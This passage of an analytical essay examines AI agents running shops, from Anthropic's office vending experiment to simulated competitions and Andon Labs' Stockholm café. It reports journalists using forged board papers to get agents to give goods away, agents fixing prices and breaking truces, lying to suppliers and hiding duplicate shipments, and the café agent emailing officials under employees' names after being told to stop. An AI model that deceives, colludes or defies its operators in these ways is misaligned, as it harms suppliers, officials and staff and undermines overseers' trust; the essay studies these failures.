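| Refunds | 10 at $15 = $150 | 30 at $15 = $450 |
| Store credits | 10 at $10 = $100 | 20 at $10 = $200 |
| Total | $650 | $760 |

Here the shop gives up more money than before, even though discounts fell sharply. If refunds and credits had started at two each instead of ten, the total would have fallen from $450 to $240. Some refunds were surely justified, since any shop that delivers late or sends the wrong item owes its customers their money. Unless we know the amounts, the 80 per cent figure is weak evidence that customers had become less able to persuade the shop to give them money.

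Boredom is a plausible part of the explanation. Researchers often see people behave differently towards something new and then return to their usual habits, which is known as a novelty effect. Anthropic noticed that after many months attempts to trick Claudius had slowed and staff had come to find an AI-run business surprisingly normal. But Petersson told Lichtenberg that after six months the machine had become "a bit boring" because it was doing so well. The effect could run both ways, since a shop that gives fewer silly answers is less fun to tease, and less teasing helps it make more money.

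Many of the early losses would have happened without bored customers playing tricks, because Claudius quoted prices without checking what the goods cost. Making it check first would help with honest customers and pranksters alike. Anthropic also found it much better at finding goods, setting prices that kept a margin and completing sales when the customer was acting in good faith. The case for better procedures is strong for these good-faith sales but weaker for discounts and gifts, which depended on how hard customers pushed.

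Anthropic does not break down its discount figures by office, though a comparison with the new shops in New York and London could have helped to settle the matter. Staff there were new to the machine when it arrived, while people in San Francisco had been teasing theirs for months. If discounts were just as rare in London's first weeks, boredom would be a poor explanation.

### The shop moves to a newsroom

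Anthropic also tried customers from outside the company. In late 2025 it lent a machine to *The Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters tested the setups from both phases in what Anthropic called an adversarial environment that it did not control. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, led the trial, which WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) describes as an experiment in AI autonomy.

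The arrangement resembled the one at Anthropic. Claudius started with $1,000 and could make individual purchases of up to $80, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Reporters soon talked it into giving away its entire inventory. They also got a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, as PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so somebody presumably approved it.

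The first setup had one agent. The second added a CEO agent to supervise Claudius, as in Anthropic's own phase two. The reporters then produced forged papers from a board of directors. Both agents ran on the same kind of model, and both accepted the papers as genuine. Anthropic had noticed this weakness in its own office, where the CEO agent, Cash, shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the trial ended after three weeks. The business lost hundreds of dollars according to Slashdot's headline, but more than $1,000 according to its summary. The larger figure would be about five times what the first office shop lost over a longer period.

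The newsroom's results are the best evidence that customers' boredom mattered at Anthropic. The newsroom had the improved setup, but its customers had not yet tired of the shop, and the agents gave the goods away again. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* likewise says that Anthropic's shop may have become profitable only because its customers lost interest.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because the reporters had practised on the first setup before they met the second, so the supervised agents faced more skilled opponents. The reporters also had a reason to win that Anthropic's staff lacked, since a shop that gives away a games console makes a better story than one that sells crisps at a fair margin. Although Anthropic did not employ them, they were still colleagues in one office, using Slack and swapping tricks, with someone else paying for the goods. The trial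 tested how the agents withstood a determined group, which has little to do with how strangers shop.

### A forged letter and a pile of orders

A second group of journalists tested a newer agent, Vendo, in 2026. Before *Fortune*'s conference for chief operating officers that June, Andon Labs gave about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters access to Vendo, which was supposed to buy essential items for attendees. Lichtenberg reports that the staff immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to get them firearms, marijuana or edible insects. It also refused when one editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior *Fortune* staff and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved.

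The forged letter and the forged board papers seem to have had different purposes, so the refusal of the letter is weak evidence that agents had learned to spot a fake within about six months. Petersson was relieved that it was not so easy to get illegal goods from an AI, so the letter apparently backed a request for something forbidden. Claudius had already refused requests of that kind in early 2025. The newsroom's papers were meant to get ordinary goods for free, and Claudius had always been weak against such attempts. Vendo was also buying for a conference rather than selling at a profit, so nobody had much reason to haggle with it over discounts.

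Vendo struggled mainly with the number of requests. With dozens arriving at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then rushed to order everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson said the agent was very good at a single task but got overwhelmed when people asked for "a hundred things in parallel".

This failure matters more for an ordinary shop than the forged letter does, because honest customers could cause it by turning up together, as they do in a café at lunchtime. A shopkeeper who wrongly records an order as filled will disappoint the customer and may not find out until the customer complains. With one event and 25 users, the trial can't show how often this failure would happen.

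### Shoppers and thieves

Most strangers in a street shop would be easier for an agent to deal with than Anthropic's staff. They look at the price and pay it or leave. Few would spend an afternoon trying to convince the agent that it had promised them a discount, especially if the shop gave them no way to argue with it. An agent with Claudius's weaknesses would therefore probably give away less per customer in a street shop than Claudius did in the lunchroom, so the phase-one losses exaggerate how much ordinary shoppers would take.

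Ordinary shoppers would be harder to sell to. Someone who cannot find the right chocolate milk walks out without mentioning it, and the shopkeeper has to work out from slow sales that the stock is wrong. Claudius had little practice at this because its customers complained in writing. Andon Labs' other early machines did not provide that practice either, since their customers also worked in or near the AI industry and sent requests over Slack. *Autonomous Organizations*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Andon Labs' founders, discusses machines at Anthropic and xAI, two AI developers where the machines had similar kinds of customers.

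Strangers can also steal anonymously. When an Anthropic employee reported that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying, Claudius asked what was missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, but it had no way to find out who they were. Messaging them might have had some chance of working in an office where everyone is on Slack, but it would be useless for a shop on the street.

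Professional fraudsters are rarer than office pranksters but much more dangerous, because they repeat whatever works until the shop notices or runs out of money, while a prankster usually stops once the joke has worked. Fraudsters would choose goods they could resell, so they would be more interested in the gold bars than the tungsten cubes. They might also seek store credit. The customer in the Happy Hour sale did not empty the shop, but a thief would have tried to spend the $50,000 of credit at once.

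Staff also played their tricks largely in the open, in the company's Slack, where the people running the experiment could read every message and change the prompts afterwards. Graham knew how Claudius had lost the $200 because someone on his team had taken it. A professional scammer would have kept quiet and used the same story on Claudius again the next day.

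## What does a shop without rivals fail to test?

Anthropic's staff could tease Claudius or complain to it, but the building had no other snack shop for them to use. Claudius therefore never had to win customers back from a competitor, as an independent retailer may have to. The office shop also didn't test how an agent would treat a rival. In simulations where several AI sellers share a street, some have tried to fix prices with their competitors.

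### What rivals do to a shopkeeper

A rival limits what a shop can charge. If the shop next door sells a drink for $2.50, few people will pay $3.00 for the same bottle. Claudius faced a looser limit, because staff could order most things online but would have to wait for them.

A shop with rivals also loses sales when it is slow. Anthropic attributed much of the second phase's improvement to prompts that made Claudius check costs and delivery times, which tended to raise prices and lengthen waits. That trade-off was worthwhile in the lunchroom, but a street retailer that made the same change would lose some orders to competitors that had the item in stock. Part of the improvement may therefore depend on having no competitor nearby.

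When sales fall, a shopkeeper with rivals has to work out whether the cause is a rival's price, the weather or a bad product, because customers who switch shops rarely say so. Mistakes about demand also cost more when competition has lowered margins. Suppose a bottle costs the shop $1.50. At a price of $3.00, the margin on one sale covers the cost of one unsold bottle, but at $2.00 it takes three sales. A shop that keeps misjudging demand at the lower price will close unless a host covers its losses.

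Having no rivals made the office shop easier to run than a street shop, so its profits in late 2025 overstate how well it would do against competitors. Claudius's losses in the first phase look worse, because no one was undercutting its prices.

### The free Coke Zero

The shop's nearest rival was the employee fridge, which held free drinks. Anthropic reported after the first phase that Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3.00 beside the fridge and kept doing so after a customer pointed out that this was foolish.

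A free drink is harder to compete with than anything a rival shop could sell, and cutting the price to $2.50 would hardly have helped. Claudius should have stopped stocking Coke Zero and used the space for something the fridge lacked. It needed no knowledge of costs or suppliers to do this, and it did not have to notice the problem on its own. The episode is a single case involving an early model, and Anthropic does not report how many cans went unsold. Still, Claudius ignored the free drinks, which were the clearest example of a rival offer in the first-phase report.

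Claudius had no other rivals but raised its prices only once, on a citrus fruit. A human shopkeeper with the only snack shop in the building would probably have tried more increases.

### A 50 per cent margin with a shop next door

Seymour Cash's rule against prices below a 50 per cent margin worked in an office where no other shop charged less. The figures below are invented. In them, 100 people a week buy a drink, and each of the two shops pays $1.50 per drink plus $60 a week in fixed costs.

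| Situation | Shop's price | Bottles sold | Trading margin | After fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $3.00 | 100 | $150 | $90 |
| Rival charges $2.50, shop keeps its rule | $3.00 | 20 | $30 | −$30 |
| Shop matches the rival | $2.50 | 50 | $50 | −$10 |
| Both shops agree to charge $3.00 | $3.00 | 50 | $75 | $15 |

With a rival next door, the rule turns a weekly profit of $90 into a loss of $30. The margin on each bottle stays at 50 per cent, so a chart of margins by product, like the one Anthropic published, would not show the loss.

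Matching the rival's price reduces the loss but does not remove it. To make a profit, the shop would have to find cheaper stock, sell something the rival doesn't have, cut its fixed costs, or agree with the rival to keep prices up. In this example, only such an agreement lets both shops profit while selling the same drink, but agreements of this kind are generally illegal.

### A simulated year

Simulation is the best available substitute for real rivals. Andon Labs' original test, which its founders described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), was meant to measure long-term coherence, the ability to keep doing a task sensibly over a long time. Each step in running the vending machine was simple, but the agents' performance often got worse as the run went on.

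In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from one outdoor vending machine in San Francisco. Andon Labs scores the model only on its final bank balance, so unsold stock does not count. The model looks for suppliers online, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and collects the cash. Deliveries can arrive late, and unhappy customers can ask for refunds at any time. Andon Labs also warns the model in the prompt that its company will not help it.

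Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with just over $8,000, according to Futurism. By 15 November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying Andon Labs' results. Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$1,074 for Astra's score, which is larger than the gap between the two models, so more runs could easily change their order.

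The scores do not deduct the cost of computing. In Andon Labs' September 2026 post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, a year's run cost $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, whose scores averaged $14,428. Deducting these costs shrinks Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from about $1,090 to about $380.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the same year, about four times Gemini 4 Carbon's balance. That estimate is weaker evidence than a score from a person who had run the simulated machine, but it seems to conflict with Petersson's opinion that people could hardly do better than the office machine. They could both be right if a lunchroom shop offers less room for skill than the simulated machine, because it has few products, no rivals and customers who name what they want.

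### Invented customers and suppliers

Simulation provides some things the office shop lacked. Every model gets the same machine, the same starting money and a full year with its seasons. Andon Labs can also run each model several times, whereas the office shop's spring 2025 run happened only once.

But a simulated shop needs invented customers. Its sales depend on the day of the week, season, weather and price. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the original paper that each product had a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a drink sells 10 bottles a day at a reference price of $2.00 and has an elasticity of −2. A 10 per cent price rise, to $2.20, would cut sales by about 20 per cent, to 8 bottles. If each bottle cost $1.50, the daily margin would rise from $5.00 to $5.60.

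An agent in such a simulation can find a good price by trying several and watching the sales. That is a real retail skill, but the simulated customers are easier to learn about than people, who may remember last week's price or take offence at an increase.

Fable 5.2's memory of the paper also makes its score harder to interpret. According to 新智元, the model knew it was in a test and suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices and paid 40 per cent more than necessary. It finished twelfth, with $9,628. Andon Labs attributed the poor result partly to this caution and partly to weak bargaining and trouble keeping track of things. The score may therefore understate how well Fable 5.2 would run a shop it believed was real.

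The suppliers are invented too, and their replies can reward behaviour that would fail with real ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. A human wholesaler might well ask to see an invoice, or already know what the other distributor charges.

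### Three machines on one street

Vending-Bench Arena adds rivals by having each agent run its own machine at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade goods and work together, but Andon Labs scores them individually. Most simulations of sellers cover a single business. *AutoVend* reviews such tests and mentions competing agents only for the Arena.

In September 2026, Andon Labs ran three models alone and then against one another, with six solo runs per model and four Arena games.

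| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models made less money when they had rivals. GPT-6 Sol was still the strongest and won three of the four games, so skill at running a machine alone carried over fairly well. Opus 5.5 finished $1,302 behind Grok 4.7 in the solo runs but $164 ahead of it in the Arena, though four games are too few to show that Opus 5.5 performs better against competition.

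These falls probably understate what a new competitor would do to a small shop. The three machines together ended with about $26,550, far more than any of the models made alone. If they had split one machine's customers, each would have lost much more of its income. Apparently, either the Arena has more customers or a single machine cannot serve everyone who would buy.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm competes with other cafés, and its *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents run businesses on the open market. For that benchmark, three models each started five online businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. Few new businesses make a profit in three days. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, having spent only $65 per business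 on advertising. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten it, so the ranking is poor evidence of which models compete well.

### Agreeing not to compete

Competition tests an agent's conduct as well as its skill, because a profit-seeking shopkeeper can escape a price war by colluding with a rival. Agents in the Arena can propose collusion, and several have.

In July 2026 Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 against one another. The agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes on his blog. It gave up one cent per bottle and became the cheapest seller on the street.

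The two drink shops in the invented example face the same temptation. If both agree to charge $3.00, each earns a trading margin of $75 a week. If one secretly cut its price to $2.99 and drew 80 of the 100 customers, it would earn about $119. Price agreements are therefore unstable unless the parties can detect and punish cheating.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechFeed, a Japanese site, reports that Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also became a wholesaler without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. At one point it noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes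 how it later moved towards similar schemes, including proposals to divide up the products.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's average balance in the competition as $11,182, but Andon Labs lists that figure as its score when running without rivals.

Collusion does not seem to be necessary for a good result. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier round of five games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and it finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, while GPT-5.5 never did. In September, none of the three competitors colluded. Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times and refused each time, although Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. A conclusion about one model's honesty as a competitor may not hold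 for its successor a few months later.

Good conduct towards rivals did not extend to suppliers. All three September models lied to them, even in solo runs, so competition from other agents was not the cause. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Astra never lied in Andon Labs' tests and earned more than any of the three, though honesty may reduce earnings for some models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and made less money, but other changes in the model could explain the lower score.

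It is uncertain how far this misconduct would carry over to a real shop. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it in the same run, calling it "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. A model may behave worse in a recognizable simulation, where nobody will get hurt, than in a real shop. Petersson argues that the misconduct is still concerning, because nobody has established that models distinguish simulations from real business as reliably as people distinguish video games from real life.

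The instructions also matter. The published prompt for Vending-Bench 2 tells the model that its bank balance is all that counts, whereas a careful owner would tell an agent to obey the law and might check its emails. Five days before Andon Labs published the July results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The two findings are compatible, because an ordinary audit may never give a model both a profit target and a competitor to write to.

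The office shop also could not test whether Claudius would fix prices, because Claudius had a profit target but no competing shopkeeper to fix them with.

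## Can the agent deal with law, tax and permits?

AI agents can already complete some of the official paperwork a shop needs, as Andon Labs' café in Stockholm showed in 2026. They are less reliable at noticing when a law applies to what they are about to do, which got the office shop's agents into trouble twice. If an agent breaks the law, the company that deployed it is responsible.

### What a small food shop has to do by law

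An independent food retailer has to register the business, keep food safe, charge the right sales tax, run a lawful payroll, respect its customers' rights and compensate anyone its products make ill. Much of this work is a fixed cost, so it burdens tiny businesses most. One example is the Stockholm café, which has fewer than ten purchases on most days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

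Even a routine duty such as sales tax takes some judgement. Anyone who sells food through a vending machine in California generally needs a seller's permit from the state's Department of Tax and Fee Administration (CDTFA). Under CDTFA's *Publication 118, Vending Machine Food Sales* (2023), a sale is not a vending machine sale if the customer can reach the item before paying. Claudius's prompt described the shop as a vending machine, but customers took goods out of a fridge and paid on a tablet. For tax purposes it was probably an ordinary shop, which would generally need a permit too.

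The tax also depends on the product. CDTFA lists carbonated soft drinks, clothing, toys and household goods among a grocer's taxable sales, so Claudius's Coke Zero and Clothius's T-shirts would be taxable. If a shop buys soda without paying sales tax and then gives it away, it owes use tax at the same rate on what it paid for the soda. Claudius gave away a lot of goods, so somebody needed to record the gifts.

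These sums matter to a very small shop. If half of the $4,127 in monthly sales assumed in the worked account were taxable at 9 per cent, and the marked prices included the tax, the shop would owe about $170 and its monthly loss would grow from $67 to about $237. If it added the tax at the checkout instead, customers would pay it, but the agent would have to know which products were taxable.

| Duty | What the owner has to do | What Anthropic reports about the agents |
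|---|---|---|
| Registration | Get permits before selling | Nothing |
| Food safety | Store food properly and throw out what has spoiled | Nothing |
| Sales tax | Charge it on the right goods and pay the state | Nothing |
| Payroll and employment law | Pay a lawful wage, deduct taxes, keep records | Claudius offered a job below the minimum wage |
| Consumer law | Honour prices and refund goods that never arrive | The agents gave refunds and store credit |
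| Contracts | Agree only to lawful ones | The agents nearly agreed to a doubtful one |
| Liability | Compensate people the shop harms | Nothing |

Someone may have done the work even where the last column has gaps. Anthropic and Andon Labs file taxes anyway, and could have dealt with the shop's without involving Claudius. Claudius's published prompt does not mention tax or permits, so the two companies presumably handled both themselves. That made the shop look more independent than it was, and probably more profitable, because a retailer with the same sales would have to pay an accountant or spend time on the returns.

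### Four hundred pounds of onions

A product engineer at Anthropic asked whether Claudius would make a contract fixing the price now for a large quantity of onions in January. Neither Claudius nor Seymour Cash, the CEO agent, saw a problem.

Seymour Cash looked up two onion wholesalers. One charged between $0.50 and $0.80 a pound, and the other gave prices only on request. Cash took the middle of that range, $0.65, and proposed a contract for 400 pounds, worth $260. In January the engineer would buy the onions from a wholesaler at that day's price. If that price was above $0.65, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop.

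| January price per pound | Engineer pays the wholesaler | Settlement with the shop | Engineer's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $200 | Engineer pays $60 | $260 |
| $0.65 | $260 | None | $260 |
| $0.80 | $320 | Shop pays $60 | $260 |
| $1.30 | $520 | Shop pays $260 | $260 |

The shop would have been betting that the price of onions would not rise, without handling any onions itself. It charged no fee for taking this risk, and because it had set its price at the middle of the range, it had no particular reason to expect a profit. If onion prices had doubled, the shop would have owed more than it lost in its first month. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and suggested using it for other bulk goods.

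Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which Anthropic says bans such contracts. Seymour Cash apologised for "the initial overreach" and cancelled the plan.

The law is narrower than Anthropic's description. The U.S. Code's *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts* (2024) bans contracts for the future delivery of onions "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", which broadly means an organised exchange. A violation is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $5,000. Two parties who agree a price over Slack are not trading on an exchange, so the ban may not have covered this contract. The deal could still have broken other American rules that restrict private bets on commodity prices, so a shopkeeper who wanted to go ahead would have needed a lawyer.

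Seymour Cash seems to have taken one employee's word when it cancelled the contract, much as Claudius did when it granted discounts. This did no harm, since the contract was a bad deal, legal or not. But a rival could use the same weakness to talk an agent out of lawful business just by naming a statute.

Most human shopkeepers have never heard of the onion law either, so the episode is weak evidence about how well an agent would handle a shop's ordinary duties.

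### Ten dollars an hour

The job offer is more telling, because every employer is supposed to know about the minimum wage. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius asked them to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that this was well below California's minimum and that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. Claudius backed down, adding that the CEO, Seymour Cash, would have to approve the job anyway. But Cash's approval would not have made the wage legal, and Cash approved most of Claudius's requests.

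San Francisco sets its own minimum wage, which was $19.18 an hour when Anthropic described the offer in December 2025. It rose to $19.61 the following July, according to Bloomberg Tax's *San Francisco Announces 2026 Minimum Wage Increases* (2026). The San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement applies it to employees who work at least two hours a week, so a part-time guard would normally qualify. An underpaid worker can sue, and the city can order the employer to pay the missing wages and penalties. If the guard had worked ten hours a week for four weeks at the $10 rate, the shop would have owed about $367 in back pay.

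The correct minimum wage also depends on where the employee does the work, as the law firm Lewitt Hackman's *Upcoming Minimum Wage Increases* explains for California. An agent hiring staff for the office shop's machines in San Francisco, New York and London would need to look up three minimums.

Claudius could almost certainly have found the minimum wage if told to, since it had web search, but it made an offer without checking. Anthropic had dealt with a similar fault in Claudius's pricing by making it research costs before quoting, and a required legal check before any contract or job offer might work the same way. Claudius had turned down requests for methamphetamine without such a check, presumably because models get far more training about illegal drugs than about wages.

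A legal check would help less with an agent that recognises a law and breaks it anyway, as Claude Opus 5 did with price-fixing in Andon Labs' simulation.

### Real permits in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café gave an agent real officials to deal with. *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, a summary by lukaspetersson, quotes the company as wanting to "add European bureaucracy" to its experiment. Andon Labs signed the lease and handed it to an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini.

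Mona analysed the lease and listed tasks in order of priority. PYMNTS reports that the critical ones included registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* explains that Swedish cafés must register before they open and can face sanctions if they don't.

Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), an Associated Press story, Mona then arranged contracts for electricity and internet and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating. Euronews (2026) attributes the claim about permits to Andon Labs, which has an interest in the result, though a café without them could hardly have stayed open for long under so much press attention. If the account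 is right, Mona did a kind of work that Claudius never had to attempt.

The seating permit shows the limits of this success. Mona applied through the Swedish police's online service, and its first application included a sketch of the site that it had generated. It had never seen the street, though it could have asked a barista for a photograph. The police sent the application back for revision and later granted the permit, according to Andon Labs' account, as quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). People also get forms returned, but they would normally know that a sketch of a site they had never visited was guesswork.

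Mona could apply only because that service did not require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use to sign in to their banks and many public services. A BankID belongs to an individual, so an agent cannot have one. When a service requires it, a person has to sign in, even if the agent has prepared the form. What an agent can do in Sweden therefore depends partly on whether each authority's website requires BankID, and not only on the agent's skill.

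Mona also pretended to be human. It emailed the city's alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. The company told it to stop, but it did it again under another employee's name. An official who relied on those emails would have believed that a particular person was vouching for every statement, and the employees could have had to explain promises they had never made.

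### What did the labour inspection show?

Mona managed its baristas over Slack and often messaged them outside working hours, which Daily Sabah calls a workplace "no-no in Sweden". One of its emergency grocery orders arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it.

According to Lichtenberg, Lukas Petersson said at *Fortune*'s June 2026 conference that Sweden's labour protection authorities had taken an interest in the café and that it had passed their inspection. This is Petersson's account alone, and it doesn't include when the inspectors came or what they examined. Andon Labs formally employs the baristas, so people handled at least part of the contracts and pay. The result may reflect well on Andon Labs as an employer, but it may be little evidence of how well Mona manages staff.

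*AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in an incident database run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, is harsher. It classifies the café as an AI incident and mentions staff's right to disconnect, the handling of leave and financial demands on workers. But an AI system generated the entry, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view. The entry is also inconsistent, stating in one place that no direct harm has occurred and in another that the café led directly to violations of labour rights. Neither the entry nor Petersson's remark settles whether Mona broke Swedish employment law.

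Hiring raises a further legal question. Mona wrote the café's job advertisement, which disclosed in its first line that an AI was doing the hiring and drew about 30 applicants, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The EU's AI Act treats many recruitment systems as high-risk, which brings extra duties, and The Northern Voices expected those duties to become a central issue from 2026. An amendment has since postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A model trained before the change could confidently give the old date, so an agent needs to look up the law even when it seems to know it.

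### People who never agreed to take part

Willison found the stories from these experiments amusing but objected when the agents started wasting outsiders' time. In the café experiment, the police had to deal with Mona's invented sketch, and suppliers received repeated emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY" when Mona wanted to change or cancel an order it had got wrong. Willison considers it unethical to run experiments that "steal time from people", and argues that a human operator should stay involved in any outgoing action that affects others.

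The objection is stronger for the police than for the suppliers. A wholesaler can charge for late changes or drop a troublesome customer, and one disposables supplier collected delivery fees when Mona placed ten separate orders in 48 hours. The police have to process every application they receive, which makes other applicants wait longer. A delivery driver is somewhere in between. Mona booked one for 5 a.m. on a Sunday without arranging a key, a door code or anywhere to leave the boxes, according to Nextgov/FCW. The driver's firm may have charged for the trip, but the driver would still have lost the morning.

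One bad sketch wastes very little police time. But an agent can produce applications far faster than an official can read them, so the same carelessness would matter much more if thousands of businesses used agents like Mona.

Andon Labs has defended the café in general terms. Hanna Petersson, a member of its technical staff, told the Associated Press that the company wants to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people and runs a business. Andon Labs also calls the café a controlled experiment, meant to show how agents fail before they operate without oversight. It stresses that it protects its workers. These are reasonable grounds for running the test, but they do not address Willison's complaint, which is about people who had no say in it.

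If a person approved every outgoing message, as he proposes, the café would no longer show whether Mona can deal with suppliers and authorities by itself. A compromise would be to review only the messages to public bodies and publish how many the reviewer stopped. That number would show how far Mona could be trusted, without the police having to read the blocked messages.

The office shop largely avoided this problem, because Claudius's emails to wholesalers reached only Andon Labs, whose staff had chosen to take part.

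### Who answers for a bad sandwich?

Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked the Associated Press who would be to blame if a customer at the café got food poisoning. European food law makes the person or company in control of a food business responsible for meeting the law's requirements, and an AI agent is not a person or a company. The café's website names a company, Vectorview AB, as its operator, according to The Northern Voices, which argues that nobody can delegate responsibility to a model.

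Suppose that Mona ordered ham, the delivery sat outside a locked door for hours, and a barista used the ham in sandwiches. Investigators might find fault with the order, the delivery and the barista's decision. The company would face any claim, because Mona has no money of its own to pay compensation and a court cannot summon it. Mona may also be running on a different model by then, since Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by June.

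An agent can handle most of the paperwork without taking on the legal duties, just as an accountant can prepare a shopkeeper's tax return while the shopkeeper still owes the tax. Mona's work on the permits is evidence that an agent can take over some of the administration. To run a business autonomously, an agent would also have to carry the legal duties, and current law gives it no way to do that.

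Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' San Francisco store, told sceptics in its blog post *On Running a Real Business* that if the store fails, "it's my failure". Luna may well have made the decisions that would lead to such a failure. But Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that when Luna recommended dismissing a worker, humans reviewed and carried out the decision. Luna's post also mentions a three-year lease. If the store closed early, the landlord would bill the company that signed the lease, not Luna.

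## How much of the running was done by people?

People did a good deal of the work of running the shop, including some of the management. At the end of the second phase, Anthropic wrote that its agents still needed "a great deal of human support", partly with deliveries and shelves and partly to get them out of trouble with customers. An agent can still run a business if people do the physical work, but it shares that job with them if they have to undo its decisions.

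### Carrying, approving, rescuing, redesigning

The human help falls into four kinds: physical work, permission, rescue and redesign.

The physical work people did was the easiest to see. Andon Labs staff occasionally came to the San Francisco office to restock the shop, and two other people looked after the fridges in their own offices. This help doesn't reduce business autonomy if the shop pays a fair price for it, because the agent still decides what to buy and what to charge, and any shopkeeper can hire someone to fill the shelves.

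Permission means a person has to agree before the agent's decision takes effect. In phase two, Anthropic withheld a payment tool so that Claudius would always check with someone before buying. People also read outgoing emails. A customer who pretended to have a million-dollar budget asked one of Andon Labs' office agents for new language-processing algorithms, and the agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about licensing some. According to Andon Labs, a human reviewer stopped the email.

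These checks could also make a shop worse. Andon Labs paid refunds by hand, and once its staff took some time to respond while customers were asking for their money. The CEO agent at that site wrote of a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and produced many useless notes and tasks. An agent that could issue refunds itself would have avoided the delay, though Claudius's record with discounts explains why people were reluctant to allow that.

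Many human employees work under similar limits. A branch manager who needs approval for large purchases has a real job, but the person who can refuse those purchases is also running the business. Needing permission is therefore compatible with Anthropic's forecast of AI middle managers, but much harder to reconcile with an agent "running a business by themselves".

A rescue is when people stop or reverse a bad decision the agent has already made. In the clearest case, Claudius mistook a vote on the CEO agent's name for an election and announced that Mihir, an employee, had won. The project's overseers had to take control back and give it to Seymour Cash, the agent they had already chosen as CEO. Seymour Cash later required CEO approval for every financial decision, so if Mihir had kept the post, he could perhaps have approved his own discounts. At another site, an agent created a board of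 directors and made a trusted customer its chairman.

Smaller rescues were probably more common. Andon Labs found that it helped to remind an agent of its profit goal and ask whether its plans were feasible. Andon Labs staff and well-meaning customers both did this. Colleagues also caught the onion contract and the unlawful wage offer. The shop's accounts leave out the losses these people prevented, so the agents' decisions look better than they were.

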